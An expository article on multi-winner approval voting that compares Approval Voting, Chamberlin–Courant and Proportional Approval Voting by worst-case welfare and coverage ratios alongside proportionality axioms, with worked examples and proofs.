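# Worst-case approximation guarantees for multi-winner voting rules, compared with axiomatic analysis

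## What is compared when one voting rule is measured against another?

Multi-winner voting theory studies elections that fill several places at once. A voting rule uses the voters' ballots to select a committee, which is a set of k candidates, where the organisers fix k in advance. A committee in this sense can be a parliament, the finalists of a competition, the sites a government picks for new hospitals, or the links on the first page of a search engine.

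Different voting rules often elect different committees from the same ballots, so choosing a rule requires some way to compare them. In the older, axiomatic approach, a theorist states a property that a good rule should have and proves whether each rule has it. Since 2018, theorists have also used methods from computer science to compare rules numerically. They choose an objective, such as the number of voters who get at least one committee member they like, and use the rule defined to maximize that objective as a reference. Every other rule's score is the fraction of the reference rule's result that it is guaranteed to achieve on any set of ballots.

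Most of this work assumes approval ballots, on which each voter marks the candidates she approves of, with no limit on the number. This takes less effort than ranking everybody, and professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers have voted this way. But as Lackner and Skowron (2022) explain in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, a voter cannot say that two candidates would work well together or that they should never sit together, and the ballot does not show whether she is indifferent or opposed to a candidate she left unmarked.

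There are n voters, and A(i) is the set of candidates whom voter i approves. The approval profile is the list of these sets. W is a committee of k candidates, and A(i) ∩ W is the set of its members whom voter i approves.

### Three aims for a committee

The right committee depends on its purpose. Judges who shortlist nominees for a prize want the k strongest candidates, and it hardly matters whether each judge finds a favourite on the list. When planners choose hospital sites, a resident mostly wants one hospital within reach and has little use for a second, but the k most popular sites might all lie in one crowded district. In a parliament, people usually expect a party with a third of the votes to hold about a third of the seats. The literature calls these aims individual excellence, diversity and proportionality.

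*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) uses a small election to show that different aims lead to different committees. There are 100 voters and three seats. Sixty-six voters approve a, b and c, another 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Candidates a, b and c have the most approvals, but a committee of those three includes no one approved by the other 34 voters. The committee of a, d and e includes someone each voter approves, but it gives one voter as many seats as the group of 66. A proportional committee would be a, b and d.

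The aims also differ in how many seat allocations they allow. In a larger example from Lackner and Skowron's book, five parties with 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 voters compete for ten seats. Individual excellence allows only one allocation, with all ten seats going to the largest party. Under proportionality, the allocation depends on how seats are rounded. The Sainte-Laguë method gives the parties 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 seats, while the D'Hondt method, which favours large parties, gives them 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Diversity requires only that every party have a seat, so 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 satisfies it as well as two seats each.

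### The rules that stand for the aims

Each aim has a rule that theorists treat as its standard representative. All three rules fit a scheme that Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, published in 1895. A voter who approves x members of a committee adds w(x) points to that committee's score, and the committee with the highest total wins. The rules differ only in the function w.

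Approval Voting (AV) uses w(x) = x, so a committee's score is the total number of approvals its members received, which economists would call its utilitarian welfare. Counting approvals is enough to find the winners, because the k candidates with the most approvals always form the highest-scoring committee.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC) uses w(0) = 0 and w(x) = 1 for every x ≥ 1, so one approved member satisfies a voter completely and further ones add nothing. A committee's score is therefore its coverage, the number of voters who approve at least one member.

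Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) lies between them, with w(x) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x. A voter's first approved committee member adds one point, the second adds half a point, and the third adds a third of a point. A group that already has two members can therefore win the next seat over an unrepresented group only if it has at least three times as many voters. Computing a winning committee under PAV or CC is NP-hard, so theorists expect no method to stay fast on all large elections.

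Formal results support pairing these rules with these aims. Lackner and Skowron (2017) study rules that score a committee using only how many candidates each voter approves and how many of those are on the committee. They examine how such rules behave on party-list profiles, where any two voters approve either exactly the same candidates or none in common. Among these rules, AV is the only one that treats all approved candidates equally when each has a single supporter. CC is the only one that always spreads the seats over as many parties as possible, starting with the largest, and PAV is the only one that reproduces the D'Hondt method.

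Sorting rules by aim still involves judgement. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) groups a wider set of rules by the same aims and warns that the categories are subjective. It lists CC under both diversity and proportionality because earlier writers had described it each way. There is some evidence that AV and CC are at opposite ends of a range. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) compared the elected committees directly instead of using the three aims. AV, CC and a third rule, Minimax Approval Voting, tended to elect the most distinct committees. The proportional rules fell between AV and CC, often nearer to AV.

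### Proportionality as a yes-or-no test

The obvious quantity to maximise is welfare for individual excellence and coverage for diversity. Proportionality has no such obvious quantity, and Brill and Peters (2023), in *Completing Priceable Committees*, call it much harder to formalise. Theorists have mostly approached it through axioms.

The two best-known axioms come from Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. Their reasoning starts from a quota. If n voters share k seats equally, then n/k voters are worth one seat. Justified representation (JR) says that a group of at least that size whose members all approve some common candidate must not end up with nothing. Formally, a committee W violates JR if there is a group V of voters such that

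- |V| ≥ n/k,
- at least one candidate belongs to A(i) for every voter i in V, and
- A(i) ∩ W is empty for every voter i in V.

Extended justified representation (EJR) extends JR to larger groups that agree on more candidates. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if a group of at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, then some voter i in the group must have |A(i) ∩ W| ≥ ℓ. When ℓ = 1, this condition is JR, so every committee that satisfies EJR also satisfies JR.

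A committee can satisfy JR but violate EJR, as an example by Aziz and colleagues shows. Of 100 voters, 98 approve a and b, one approves c, and one approves d. There are three seats, so the quota is 33⅓. The committee of a, c and d satisfies JR because the 98 voters, the only group large enough to claim a seat, are represented by a. It violates EJR because those 98 voters exceed twice the quota and agree on two candidates. At least one of them is therefore entitled to two approved members, but each has only a. This committee is one that CC would elect, since it covers all 100 voters.

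EJR guarantees ℓ approved committee members to at least one voter in the group because guaranteeing them to every voter in it is impossible, even for ℓ = 1. Suppose twelve voters fill three seats, so the quota is four. Arranged in a ring, the voters form four groups of four, with neighbouring groups overlapping in one voter. Each group has its own candidate, whom all four members approve, and two of those members approve nobody else. Giving every voter an approved representative would therefore require electing all four candidates, but the committee has only three seats.

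Aziz and colleagues show that AV can violate JR at every committee size of three or more. CC always satisfies JR but can violate EJR, as the example shows. PAV satisfies both, and no other choice of weights in Thiele's scheme does.

### From one election to every election

Each ratio is first calculated for a single profile. The utilitarian ratio of a committee is its welfare divided by the highest welfare any committee of k candidates could reach on the same ballots. The representation ratio is its coverage divided by the highest possible coverage. Since AV attains the maximum welfare and CC the maximum coverage, the two ratios compare a committee with those that AV and CC select.

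*Utilitarian Welfare and Representation Guarantees of Approval-Based Multiwinner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) illustrates the arithmetic with an election for three seats. Thirty voters approve candidates c1, c2 and c3, twenty approve c4, c5 and c6, and five approve c7, c8 and c9.

AV elects c1, c2 and c3. Each has 30 approvals, so welfare is 90, but the committee covers only 30 of the 55 voters. CC elects one candidate from each triple, such as c1, c4 and c7, which covers all 55 voters with 30 + 20 + 5 = 55 approvals. Under PAV, the largest group's first seat adds 30 points to the score, its second 15 and its third 10. The middle group's first seat adds 20 and its second 10, and the smallest group's first adds 5. The three largest gains are 30, 20 and 15, so PAV elects two candidates from the first triple and one from the second, such as c1, c2 and c4. That committee has 30 + 30 + 20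 = 80 approvals and covers 50 voters.

| Rule | Committee | Welfare | Coverage | Utilitarian ratio | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | c1, c2, c3 | 90 | 30 | 90/90 = 1 | 30/55 ≈ 0.55 |
| PAV | c1, c2, c4 | 80 | 50 | 80/90 ≈ 0.89 | 50/55 ≈ 0.91 |
| CC | c1, c4, c7 | 55 | 55 | 55/90 ≈ 0.61 | 55/55 = 1 |

Each committee in the table differs from the one above it by one seat. The first change loses 10 approvals and represents 20 more voters, while the second loses 25 approvals and represents only five more, so PAV's committee, in the middle, looks like a good compromise on this profile. The axioms capture only part of this difference. The quota is 55/3, or about 18.3, so the group of twenty is entitled to a seat under JR, and AV's committee violates the axiom. The other two committees both satisfy EJR, because even the largest group falls short of the 36.7 voters needed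 for a second seat. EJR therefore doesn't favor either of them, although their utilitarian ratios are 0.89 for PAV and 0.61 for CC.

One profile says little about a rule, however, because somebody else can always produce a less flattering one. A guarantee removes the choice of profile by taking the worst. Write R(A, k) for the set of committees that rule R elects on profile A, and u(W) for the welfare of committee W on that profile. The utilitarian guarantee of R is the function

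κ(k) = inf over all profiles A of [ min over W in R(A, k) of u(W) ] ÷ [ max over all W with k members of u(W) ].

Putting coverage in place of welfare gives the representation guarantee. Both functions take values between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

The denominator is the reference rule's result. It must come from the same profile as the numerator, since 80 approvals may be a good result in one election and a poor one in another.

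The numerator takes the minimum over tied winning committees. In an example from Lackner and Skowron's book, twelve voters choose four of seven candidates. Candidate a has eight approvals, b and c have four each, and d and f tie for the fourth seat with two each. AV therefore has two winning committees. The one with d leaves three voters without an approved member, and the one with f leaves two. CC can cover all twelve voters, so AV's representation ratio is either 9/12 or 10/12, depending on the tie-break. The definition takes 9/12 so that no part of a rule's guarantee depends on luck or on a tie-breaking method separate from the rule.

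The guarantee is defined as an infimum, the greatest number that no ratio falls below, because there may be no single worst profile at which a minimum is reached. Suppose there are three seats, x voters approve the same three candidates, and three further candidates are each approved by a different voter outside this group. CC elects one of the popular candidates and two of the others, for a total of x + 2 approvals, while AV would collect 3x. The ratio is 12/30, or 0.4, with ten voters in the large group, 0.34 with a hundred, and 0.334 with a thousand. It gets arbitrarily close to 1/3 as x grows but never reaches it, and CC's utilitarian guarantee for three seats is 1/3.

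The result depends only on the committee size k because the definition holds k fixed and takes the infimum over every profile, which covers every number of voters, every number of candidates and every pattern of approvals. Often the number of voters would not matter anyway. For example, multiplying the three groups of the 30/20/5 election by a thousand leaves every ratio in the table unchanged. A guarantee that depends only on k also suits the person choosing a rule, who knows how many seats there are but does not yet know the ballots.

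A guarantee is thus a function of the committee size k, and what matters is mostly how fast it falls as k grows. AV's utilitarian guarantee is 1 for every k, and so is CC's representation guarantee. AV's representation guarantee and CC's utilitarian guarantee both fall to 1/k. Lackner and Skowron take 1/k as the baseline and expect any true compromise between the two rules to do better on both objectives. The ratios in the table above are well above this baseline. With three seats, AV's representation ratio was 0.55, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.33.

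Papers use slightly different terms. For many rules nobody has found the exact infimum, only a lower and an upper bound on it, so Brill and Peters use "guarantee" for any proven lower bound on a ratio, even if it is not the best possible. They also apply the term to single committees as well as to rules.

### An unusual use of approximation

The approach began with Lackner and Skowron's *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (2018), which called the two functions the "AV-guarantee" and "CC-guarantee". A short version appeared at a conference in 2019. The fuller paper, which later authors usually date to 2020, added further rules and adopted the current names. It gives several reasons for choosing AV and CC as references. AV adds up utilities, which is the classical idea of social welfare, and CC is the simplest rule that maximises representation on approval ballots. Both rules are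 well understood, and their aims differ so much that they make a useful pair of axes. PAV would be harder to use as a third axis, since its score is only one of many ways to measure proportionality.

Computer scientists have long used ratios of this sort to evaluate approximation algorithms. They take a problem that is too hard to solve exactly, design a fast algorithm for it, and prove that the algorithm's answer is never worse than, say, half the optimum. If somebody finds a better algorithm, there is no reason to keep using the old one. Lackner and Skowron instead apply the ratios to existing voting rules. PAV is not designed to maximise approvals, and it has other properties that simple approval counting (AV) lacks, so AV's higher approval total is no criticism of it. The ratio measures how far PAV can fall short of that total in return for those properties. The usual relation between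 hard and easy is also reversed, since PAV is NP-hard to compute, while AV, the benchmark it is measured against, only requires counting approvals.

The two uses overlap in one case, sequential CC, which fills the seats one by one, each time adding the candidate who covers the most voters not yet covered. It is a fast approximation algorithm for CC, and people also study it as a voting rule. The known theorem on the algorithm's approximation quality therefore also gives the rule's representation guarantee, which is never below 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

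Voting theorists had used approximation before. Lackner and Skowron mention work by Procaccia and Rosenschein from 2006 on how well rules that use only voters' rankings can approximate the decision that would be best by the voters' numerical utilities. In that setting, a rule falls short because it lacks information. PAV, by contrast, uses the same ballots as AV and falls short in welfare because it is designed for a different goal.

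Welfare measures the good a committee does only if a voter's utility is the number of elected candidates she approves, so that a fourth approved member is worth as much to her as the first. Brill and Peters describe this as the common assumption, but there are alternatives. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) defines both this utility and one in which an approved candidate is worth that candidate's cost. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) lets candidates differ in quality, and its welfare measure equals the usual one when every quality is 1.

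The choice of utility function matters even when all candidates are alike. Aziz and colleagues read PAV's weights as utilities with diminishing returns, with a second approved member worth half as much to a voter as the first. On that reading, PAV maximises the sum of utilities and AV falls short of the maximum. In the 30/20/5 election, the AV and CC committees would each score 55 against PAV's 65, a ratio of about 0.85. Coverage depends less on this assumption because it counts the voters whose utility is above zero, and that number is the same whether the second approved member is worth a whole point or half of one.

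## How is a worst-case ratio proved?

Proving a worst-case ratio exactly requires a lower bound and a matching upper bound. The lower bound must hold on every profile, so its proof can rely only on the rule's definition and on counting. The upper bound needs only one bad profile for each committee size, or a family of profiles whose ratios approach the bound. If the two bounds differ, the true value lies between them, and a sharper argument or a worse profile could narrow the gap.

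The gap between the lower and upper bounds matters more for some guarantees than for others. For PAV's utilitarian guarantee, Lackner and Skowron prove a lower bound of 1/(2 + √k) and an upper bound of 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k, where ⌊√k⌋ is √k rounded down. With k = 100 seats, these are 0.083 and 0.19. The value is uncertain by a factor of more than two, but both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so the rate of decline is clear. Less is known about the representation guarantee of sequential PAV, which fills the seats one at a time. The lower bound is 1/(log k + 2), which falls towards zero as committees grow, while the upper bound stays just above 1/2. These bounds leave open whether sequential PAV always reaches some fixed fraction of the best possible coverage.

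### AV and CC measured against each other

AV's representation guarantee is exactly 1/k. For the lower bound, let p be the number of voters who approve the most popular candidate. AV always elects a candidate with p approvals, so its committee covers at least p voters. No committee can cover more than kp voters, because each of its k members has at most p supporters. The ratio is therefore at least p/(kp) = 1/k.

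For the upper bound, Lackner and Skowron divide the voters into k groups, each approving its own list of k candidates. One group has g + 1 voters and the others have g. AV gives every seat to the largest group's candidates and covers g + 1 voters, while CC takes one candidate from each list and covers all kg + 1. With ten seats and g = 100, AV covers 101 of 1,001 voters, a ratio of 0.101, and the ratio approaches 1/10 as g grows. Without the extra voter in the first group, all candidates would tie, and AV would reach the ratio 1/k only if the tie-break chose every winner from the same list.

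CC's utilitarian guarantee is also 1/k. The lower bound uses the pigeonhole principle: if k candidates share a total of U approvals, at least one of them has U/k or more. Let U be the welfare of AV's committee, and let c be a member of it with at least U/k approvals. Any committee that includes c covers at least U/k voters, and CC's committee covers at least as many as any other. Its welfare can't be lower than its coverage, since each covered voter contributes at least one approval. In symbols,

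welfare of CC's committee ≥ its coverage ≥ approvals of c ≥ U/k.

The bad profile extends the three-seat example from the previous section to k seats, with g voters in the large group. CC's committee has g + k − 1 approvals and AV's has gk, so the ratio tends to 1/k as g grows.

The proofs of both lower bounds use only one good committee member. The same reasoning therefore guarantees 1/k on both objectives for any rule that always elects a candidate with the most approvals, however badly it fills the other k − 1 seats. Proving a better guarantee requires an argument about the whole committee.

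### PAV's welfare

Lackner and Skowron prove PAV's bound of 1/(2 + √k) by considering what would happen if a popular candidate whom PAV left out replaced each elected member in turn.

Let W be a committee that PAV elects. Let x(i) be the number of members of W whom voter i approves, and let v be the coverage of W. If W contains all of AV's committee, the utilitarian ratio is 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let c be the most popular member of AV's committee who is not in W, and let p be the number of voters who approve c.

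**One swap.** Suppose c replaces a member d. A voter who approves c but not d adds 1/(x(i) + 1) to the PAV score, because c becomes one more approved member on top of the x(i) she already has. A voter who approves d but not c takes away 1/x(i). A voter who approves both makes no difference. The score therefore changes by at least

[sum of 1/(x(i) + 1) over the supporters of c] − [sum of 1/x(i) over the supporters of d].

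This is only a lower bound because the formula counts a voter who approves both candidates as a small loss, when her true contribution is zero.

Now let c replace each of the k members of W in turn, always starting again from W, and add up the changes. The sum over the supporters of c is the same for every swap. Call it G, so the k swaps contribute kG to the total. In the sums over the supporters of d, voter i appears once for each of the x(i) members she approves, and each appearance subtracts 1/x(i). In total, she subtracts exactly 1 if W covers her and nothing if it doesn't. The k changes therefore add up to at least kG − v.

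W has the highest PAV score of any committee, so no swap can raise the score. The sum of the changes therefore can't be positive, so G ≤ v/k.

**From reciprocals to averages.** G is a sum of reciprocals, but welfare is a sum of the x(i) themselves. The inequality between the harmonic and arithmetic means connects the two. For any p positive numbers, the sum of their reciprocals is at least p² divided by their sum. For 1 and 3, for example, the reciprocals add up to 4/3, and p² divided by the sum is 4/4 = 1.

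Here the numbers are x(i) + 1 for the p supporters of c. Let S be the sum of x(i) over these supporters, which is the number of approvals they give to members of W. Then p²/(S + p) ≤ G ≤ v/k, and rearranging gives

S/p ≥ kp/v − 1.

The left side is the number of committee members that a supporter of c approves on average. PAV can therefore leave out a very popular candidate only if that candidate's supporters already approve many committee members.

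Any members that AV's committee shares with W contribute at most u(W), the welfare of W. Each other member of AV's committee has at most p approvals. AV's welfare is therefore at most u(W) + kp, and the remaining step is to compare kp with u(W).

- If v ≥ p√k, then kp ≤ v√k. Since u(W) is at least v, AV's welfare is at most (1 + √k) · u(W).
- If v ≤ p√k, the inequality for S/p can be written as kp ≤ v + (v/p) · S. Neither v nor S exceeds u(W), and v/p is at most √k, so kp ≤ (1 + √k) · u(W). AV's welfare is then at most (2 + √k) · u(W).

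PAV's utilitarian ratio is therefore at least 1/(2 + √k) in both cases.

The square root comes from balancing two limits on kp/u(W), the extra approvals AV might collect relative to PAV's welfare. If t = v/p, counting covered voters gives a limit of k/t, and counting the approvals from the supporters of c gives a limit of 1 + t. As t rises, the first limit falls and the second grows. They are about equal when t is near √k, where both are roughly √k. The table below applies the inequalities to a committee of 100 that covers 1,000 voters.

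| Approvals of c | Average number of members approved by supporters of c, at least | PAV's welfare, at least | Extra approvals for AV, at most | Utilitarian ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49 | 24,500 | 50,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 9 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |

If c has 500 approvals, PAV's welfare must be high because the voters who approve c already approve many of the elected members. If c has only 20, electing c and similar candidates adds little to AV's welfare. The bound is weakest when c has an intermediate number of approvals, v/√k = 100.

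The middle row also shows where the proof gives a weaker bound than it could. The supporters of c give at least 900 approvals to W and the covered voters give at least 1,000, but the proof uses only the larger number, even though the two counts mostly include different approvals. The 1,000 covered voters each approve at least one member of W, and the 100 supporters of c approve, on average, at least eight more beyond their first. PAV's welfare is therefore at least 1,800.

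Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, adds the two contributions together. The calculation is short if no elected candidate is more popular than c, so that AV's welfare is at most kp. Write α for kp/v. First approvals contribute v to PAV's welfare, and the supporters of c contribute at least p(α − 2) beyond that. Dividing the sum by kp gives

utilitarian ratio ≥ 1/α + α/k − 2/k.

The right side is smallest when α = √k, where it equals 2/√k − 2/k. Baychkov shows that the same bound holds when some elected candidates are more popular than c. With 100 seats, this bound raises the lower bound from 0.083 to 0.18, just below the upper bound of 0.19. Almost all of the gap between the original bounds came from the earlier proof of the lower bound, and PAV's true guarantee is close to the upper bound.

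Both proofs need only that no single swap improves W's PAV score, not that W is the best committee overall. This matters in practice because finding PAV's winning committee is NP-hard. A computer can instead start from any committee and keep making swaps that raise the score. Baychkov shows that if it ignores swaps that gain 1/(8nk⁴) or less, it finishes in polynomial time and the resulting committee still has a utilitarian ratio of at least 2/√k − 2/k.

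### PAV's coverage

Swaps also show that PAV covers at least half as many voters as CC. The proof pairs the members of PAV's committee W one-to-one with the members of CC's committee, matching anyone who sits on both with herself. It then replaces each member of W with her partner, one at a time, starting from W each time. As before, no swap can raise the PAV score, so the changes add up to at most zero.

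The losses total at most v, because each voter whom W covers contributes at most 1. A voter whom CC covers and PAV doesn't has no approved member in W, so the PAV score rises by 1 when a candidate she approves joins. If there were more than v such voters, the gains would exceed the losses and at least one swap would raise the score, which is impossible. CC therefore covers at most v voters whom PAV misses and at most 2v in all, so PAV's representation ratio is at least 1/2.

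Lackner and Skowron also give a family of profiles on which PAV does almost this badly. With ten seats and 200 voters, it looks like this:

- 100 voters all approve the same ten candidates.
- The other 100 voters form ten groups of ten, and each group approves a single candidate of its own.

Suppose nine of the ten common candidates already have seats. Electing the tenth would give each of the 100 voters a tenth approved member, which adds 100 × 1/10 = 10 points. Electing a small group's candidate would give ten voters their first approved member, which also adds 10 points. The two choices therefore tie under PAV, and one of its winning committees consists of all ten common candidates, covering 100 voters. CC elects one common candidate and nine from the small groups, covering 100 + 90 = 190. The representation ratio is 100/190, or about 0.526.

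PAV's other winning committees replace one common candidate with a small group's candidate and cover 110 voters, for a ratio of 0.579. The lower ratio of 0.526 doesn't depend on the tie. If every group is 1,000 times larger and the large group has one extra voter, the tenth common candidate adds 10,000.1 points and a small group's candidate adds 10,000, so PAV elects all ten common candidates without a tie. They cover 100,001 of a possible 190,001 voters, so the ratio is still 0.526.

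JR allows this result. With 200 voters and ten seats, the quota is 20, so each group of ten has half the voters it needs to claim a seat. But together the small groups make up half the electorate, and PAV may leave all of them without a representative.

For general k, the ratio in this family is 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2), which is the same as k/(2k − 1). A closer count raises the lower bound to exactly this value. The proof above charges a loss of 1 for every voter whom PAV covers, even if CC covers her too. A voter whom both committees cover in fact loses at most 1 − 1/k, for one of two reasons:

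- Some swap may exchange one candidate she approves for another. That swap costs her nothing, so she avoids a loss of 1/x(i), which is at least 1/k.
- Otherwise, a candidate she approves replaces someone she doesn't. She then approves at most k − 1 members of W, and the swap gains her 1/(x(i) + 1), which is again at least 1/k.

If PAV's committee covers v voters and b of them are also covered by CC's, then CC's committee covers at most v − b/k voters whom PAV's misses. Its total coverage is therefore at most v + b(1 − 1/k). Since b can't exceed v, this is at most v(2 − 1/k), and PAV's ratio is at least k/(2k − 1). This lower bound matches the upper bound, so PAV's representation guarantee is exactly 2/3 for two seats and 10/19 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the committee grows.

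### Sequential CC

Sequential CC gives each seat in turn to the candidate who covers the most voters not yet covered, breaking ties by a fixed order. Its first choice is always a candidate with the most approvals, so its utilitarian guarantee is at least 1/k. The bad profile for CC shows that the guarantee is no higher. Its coverage guarantee is much better.

Choosing a committee by coverage is the maximum coverage problem from computer science, in which the goal is to choose k sets from a collection that together contain as many elements as possible. The voters are the elements, and each candidate is the set of her supporters. Sequential CC is the standard greedy algorithm for this problem. Lackner and Skowron take the algorithm's guarantee from Lu and Boutilier (2011), who rely on a general theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978.

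For coverage, the argument is short. Let M be the number of voters whom CC covers. At some point in the process, let D be the shortfall, meaning M minus the number of voters covered so far. CC's k members together cover at least D voters who are still uncovered. By the pigeonhole principle, one of them covers at least D/k of these voters. Sequential CC chooses the candidate who adds the most, so its next choice also adds at least D/k. Each round therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/k. It starts at M, and after k rounds it is at most M(1 − 1/k)^k. The committee covers at least

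1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of what CC covers. This is 0.75 for two seats, 0.704 for three and 0.651 for ten. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms.

The same reasoning works when the greedy committee and the committee it is compared with differ in size. *Limitations of Greed*, a 2020 paper on influence in networks, states that k greedy choices cover at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/ℓ)^k of what any ℓ sets cover. For example, ten greedy choices cover at least 89% as many voters as the best five candidates do.

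A profile from 1978 shows that the bound for k seats is exact. *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (2026) describes it for any k. For three seats, it has 27 voters, one for each three-digit string of 1s, 2s and 3s. Voters whose last digit is 1, 2 or 3 support candidate b1, b2 or b3 respectively, so these three candidates together cover everyone. Voters whose first digit is 1 also support candidate a1, and those whose second digit is 1 also support a2.

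All five candidates have nine approvals, so sequential CC may begin with a1. That leaves 18 voters uncovered. Each of the remaining candidates would cover six of them, so a2 may come next. Of the 12 voters still uncovered, each of b1, b2 and b3 covers four. The committee therefore covers 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 of the 27 voters, or 0.704, which equals the lower bound. The fixed tie-breaking order does not prevent this, because one can always name the candidates so that a1 and a2 come first.

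In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage can guarantee a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε for any ε > 0, as *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) recounts. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that problems such as computing PAV's or CC's winners had fast exact algorithms. Feige's theorem also limits voting rules, because if a rule's winners are easy to compute for every committee size, its representation guarantee can't stay above 0.632 by a fixed margin.

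The theorem concerns methods that must work for every k, so it is consistent with the higher guarantees for two or three seats. If k is fixed at three, a computer can check every committee in polynomial time. That soon becomes impractical as k rises, and *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) notes that under suitable assumptions the problem remains hard to approximate even for small k.

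Stronger guarantees are possible if the ballots have some structure. Suppose there are m candidates and every voter approves at least q of them. In each round, some candidate then covers at least a fraction q/m of the uncovered voters, because each of these voters approves at least q of the at most m remaining candidates. After k rounds, at most (1 − q/m)^k of all voters remain uncovered. With 50 candidates, ten seats and at least ten approvals per ballot, sequential CC covers at least 89% of all voters. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* also cites a result by Peters that CC's winning committee, the exact optimum, can be computed efficiently if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that every voter approves an unbroken stretch of it.

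## How much must any proportional committee give up?

With 100 seats, PAV can collect only 19% of the approvals that AV would. Lackner and Skowron show that, on the profile where this happens, every rule that meets a very mild requirement they call weak proportionality does just as badly.

Weak proportionality applies only to party-list profiles. A party's share is its fraction of the voters multiplied by the committee size k. If every party's share is a whole number and every party has enough candidates to fill it, the rule must give each party exactly its share. For example, parties with 60, 20 and 20 voters must get 6, 2 and 2 of ten seats. If one voter moves from the third party to the first, the shares become 6.1, 2 and 1.9, and weak proportionality no longer requires anything.

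Michel Balinski and Peyton Young, who wrote a standard work on dividing seats among parties, regard this as a minimal requirement for any method. The D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë methods both meet it, because they differ only in how they round. EJR implies it too, because it guarantees at least ℓ seats to a party with a whole share of ℓ, and since the shares add up to k, no party can get more. JR does not imply it, since CC satisfies JR but could divide the ten seats 4, 3 and 3.

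### The limit on welfare

Suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats. Ten of them form a bloc that approves the same 100 candidates, and each of the other 90 approves one candidate of her own. The bloc's proportional share is ten seats, and every other voter's is one. A weakly proportional rule therefore elects ten of the bloc's candidates, with ten approvals each, and the other voters' 90 candidates, with one each, for a total of 190 approvals. AV fills all 100 seats with the bloc's candidates, for a total of 1,000, so the utilitarian ratio is 190/1,000 = 0.19.

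For k seats, k voters and a bloc of s voters, the proportional committee has s² + (k − s) approvals and AV's has sk. The ratio is

s/k + 1/s − 1/k.

Lackner and Skowron set s = ⌊√k⌋. Then s² is at most k, so s/k is at most 1/s, and the ratio is at most 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k. No weakly proportional rule can have a utilitarian guarantee above this bound. The ratio on this profile equals the bound when k is a perfect square and is a little lower otherwise. With 80 seats, for example, the ratio is 0.2125 and the bound is 0.2375.

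The next table keeps 100 seats and 100 voters but changes the size of the bloc.

| Voters in the bloc | Approvals, proportional committee | Approvals, AV | Approvals lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 200 | 98 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 120 | 500 | 380 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 190 | 1,000 | 810 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 480 | 2,000 | 1,520 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 5,000 | 2,450 | 0.51 |

A bloc of two can't cause much loss, because its candidates have only one more approval each than the others. A bloc of 50 is entitled to half the seats, so the proportional committee already includes many of the popular candidates. In the formula, 1/s falls and s/k rises as the bloc grows, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at s = √k. The number of approvals lost is still rising at that point, but AV's total rises faster.

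### The limit on coverage

Lackner and Skowron also state that the representation guarantee of a weakly proportional rule is at most 3/4 + 3/(8k − 4). For 100 seats, their profile has 200 voters. A bloc of 100 voters approves the same 100 candidates, and each of the other voters approves one candidate of her own. If the bloc gets its proportional share of 50 seats, the other 50 seats can cover only 50 of the remaining 100 voters, so the committee covers at most 150. CC gives the bloc one seat and covers 199. The ratio is 150/199, or about 0.754. For any even k, the ratio is (k + k/2)/(2k − 1), which equals the stated limit.

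This argument is mistaken, however. Each voter outside the bloc has a share of half a seat, so weak proportionality as defined doesn't apply to the profile. Weak proportionality can't limit coverage at all, because when every share is a whole number, every party gets at least one seat and the proportional committee covers everybody. A rule that gave every party its exact share on those profiles and elected CC's committee on all others would be weakly proportional and have a representation guarantee of 1.

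The calculation does work for a somewhat stronger requirement called lower quota, which gives every party at least its share rounded down, whether or not the other parties' shares are whole numbers. Lower quota guarantees the bloc its 50 seats, and so does EJR on this profile. The limit of about 3/4 therefore holds for PAV and every other rule that satisfies EJR.

When the number of seats k is odd, the bloc has k + 1 voters and k − 1 voters are outside it. The bloc is entitled to (k + 1)/2 seats, and a committee that gives it those seats covers at most (3k + 1)/2 voters. CC can cover all 2k voters, so the ratio is at most 3/4 + 1/(4k), slightly below the stated limit.

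The bloc's seats after its first add nothing to coverage. Suppose the bloc makes up a fraction x of the electorate and takes the same fraction of the seats, while the other voters form k small groups of equal size. The remaining seats reach only a fraction 1 − x of the other voters, so the committee covers about x + (1 − x)² of the electorate. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. A larger committee doesn't make this loss worse, whereas the limit on welfare falls towards zero as k grows.

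### The price of justified representation

The welfare limit also applies to committees that satisfy JR, even though JR doesn't imply weak proportionality. In the election with 100 voters and 100 seats, the quota is one voter, so JR requires every voter to have an approved candidate on the committee. This fills 90 seats with individual candidates. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* points out that JR leaves no choice about these candidates. Every committee that satisfies JR has exactly 190 approvals.

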